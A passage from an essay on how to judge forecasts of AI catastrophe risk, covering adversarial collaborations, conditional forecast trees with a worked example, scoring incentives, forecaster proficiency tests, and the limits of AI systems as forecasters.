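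The rankings of questions are also uncertain. Each group had only 11 people, who spent about ten minutes on most questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the participants at random, the order of many of the sceptics' questions looked like noise. The typical participant's best question provided 5% of the maximum information in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics, but both figures are probably too high, because each person's best question was picked from more than thirty rough estimates.

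Over the project, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing political response to AI. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Participants in adversarial collaborations often hold to their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them, and about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

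### Conditional trees and conditions that fail

A conditional tree links several such questions in order. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build these trees to find informative questions about AI risk. Metaculus then opened four of the best questions to the public in its own *Conditional Trees* (2024), and asked how each answer would change the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

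Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a dangerous ability appears by 2030. They give a 30% chance of a major AI disaster by 2040 if it does, and 5% if it doesn't. They then estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100 for each of the four combinations of these outcomes.

| Ability by 2030 | Disaster by 2040 | Chance of this branch | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 14% | 8% |
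| No | Yes | 4% | 20% |
| No | No | 76% | 1% |

The overall risk is about 4.5%. It would rise to 14.6% if the ability appeared and fall to about 2% if it didn't. Publishing the tree commits the forecaster to these changes, so readers can check later whether the forecaster made them. Readers can also put their own numbers into the tree, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests.

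A scorer can mark a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and usually cancels it otherwise. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, but their incentive to do so shrinks as the condition becomes less likely. An error of ten points carries an expected Brier penalty of 0.01 on an ordinary question and 0.0001 on one whose condition has a 1% chance. Someone could therefore make careless claims about a world with dangerous AI and probably never be penalized for them. The risk figures in the last column of the tree are even harder to check, because three of the four will never apply and the other won't resolve until 2100.

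A reader can instead check whether forecasters update as they said they would. The two biosecurity surveys described earlier suggest that they may not. This check measures whether people understand their own reasoning, so a forecaster who faithfully follows a bad plan for updating will pass.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think mandates save lives. Similarly, forecasters might expect higher AI risk if strict AI laws pass, because the laws would suggest that something alarming had happened. In their COVID-19 study, Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine each policy starting immediately with everything else unchanged. This isolates the policy's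 effect, but no one will observe the imagined scenario.

### Testing the forecaster

When a forecast has not resolved, it may still be possible to assess the forecaster. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that research on crowd forecasts has mostly taken individual skill as given and looked for better ways to combine forecasts. Himmelstein and colleagues list several traits that predict accuracy, including numerical reasoning, coherence and a habit of revising beliefs in small steps, but past accuracy predicts it better than any of them.

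A record of past accuracy takes time to build. In the newsletter Telling the Future, a forecaster who took part in the Good Judgment Project estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from luck reliably, and that the project needed nine months to reach that number. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour assessment meant to measure general forecasting ability across many subjects. An earlier version of the paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

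The 75% figure is remarkably high, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. In the Good Judgment Project, luck accounted for about 35% of the variation in a year's scores. No test of ability can predict luck, so a test could have explained at most about 65% of that variation. The 75% must therefore refer to more reliable scores or to an estimate of accuracy with some of the luck removed.

The test would also be less useful for comparing people who are all good forecasters. If it explains 75% of the variance in a broad sample, it would explain only 25% in a group whose test scores are a third as spread out, assuming its errors stay the same size. It is therefore better suited to recruiting a panel than to choosing between superforecasters.

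For AI risk, a high score on the test would be a reason to listen to someone on questions that resemble those used to validate it. It would be little help in judging their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, since short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run risk estimates in the 2022 tournament.

### What AI forecasters add

Most of these substitutes are easier to use with AI forecasters. Paleka and colleagues could run 5,000 sets of related questions through most of their models, far more than a person would answer. They also wrote another 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can therefore measure an AI system's coherence precisely long before they can measure its accuracy on the same questions.

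Thousands of answers make a better track record when they cover many unrelated subjects. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions on 100 unrelated subjects, ten on each, and the outcomes within a subject have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the record is equivalent to about 270 independent questions. If all 1,000 questions depend on the pace of AI progress, with the same correlation, they are equivalent to about three. AI systems can ease the shortage of evidence about general forecasting skill, but they can't produce more independent outcomes about AI. Testing them on questions from past decades would add outcomes with other causes, but a model may have learned the answers in training.

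Agreement between AI systems is even weaker evidence than agreement between people. Two copies of one model can predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly, so they would earn the full reward under reciprocal scoring however inaccurate those forecasts were. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench nearly matched the market prices it was shown, so it would have an excellent proxy score against those prices. If different models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts is worth no more than 1.25 independent forecasters, however many models are included.

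AI systems may be most useful for the conditional forecasts that people rarely have time to make. A full tree of ten yes/no questions needs 1,023 probabilities, which a model could supply in minutes. Readers could use these probabilities to find where two forecasters' views diverge and to choose questions that would distinguish between those views. But events will follow only one path through the tree, so at most ten of the 1,023 probabilities can be scored.
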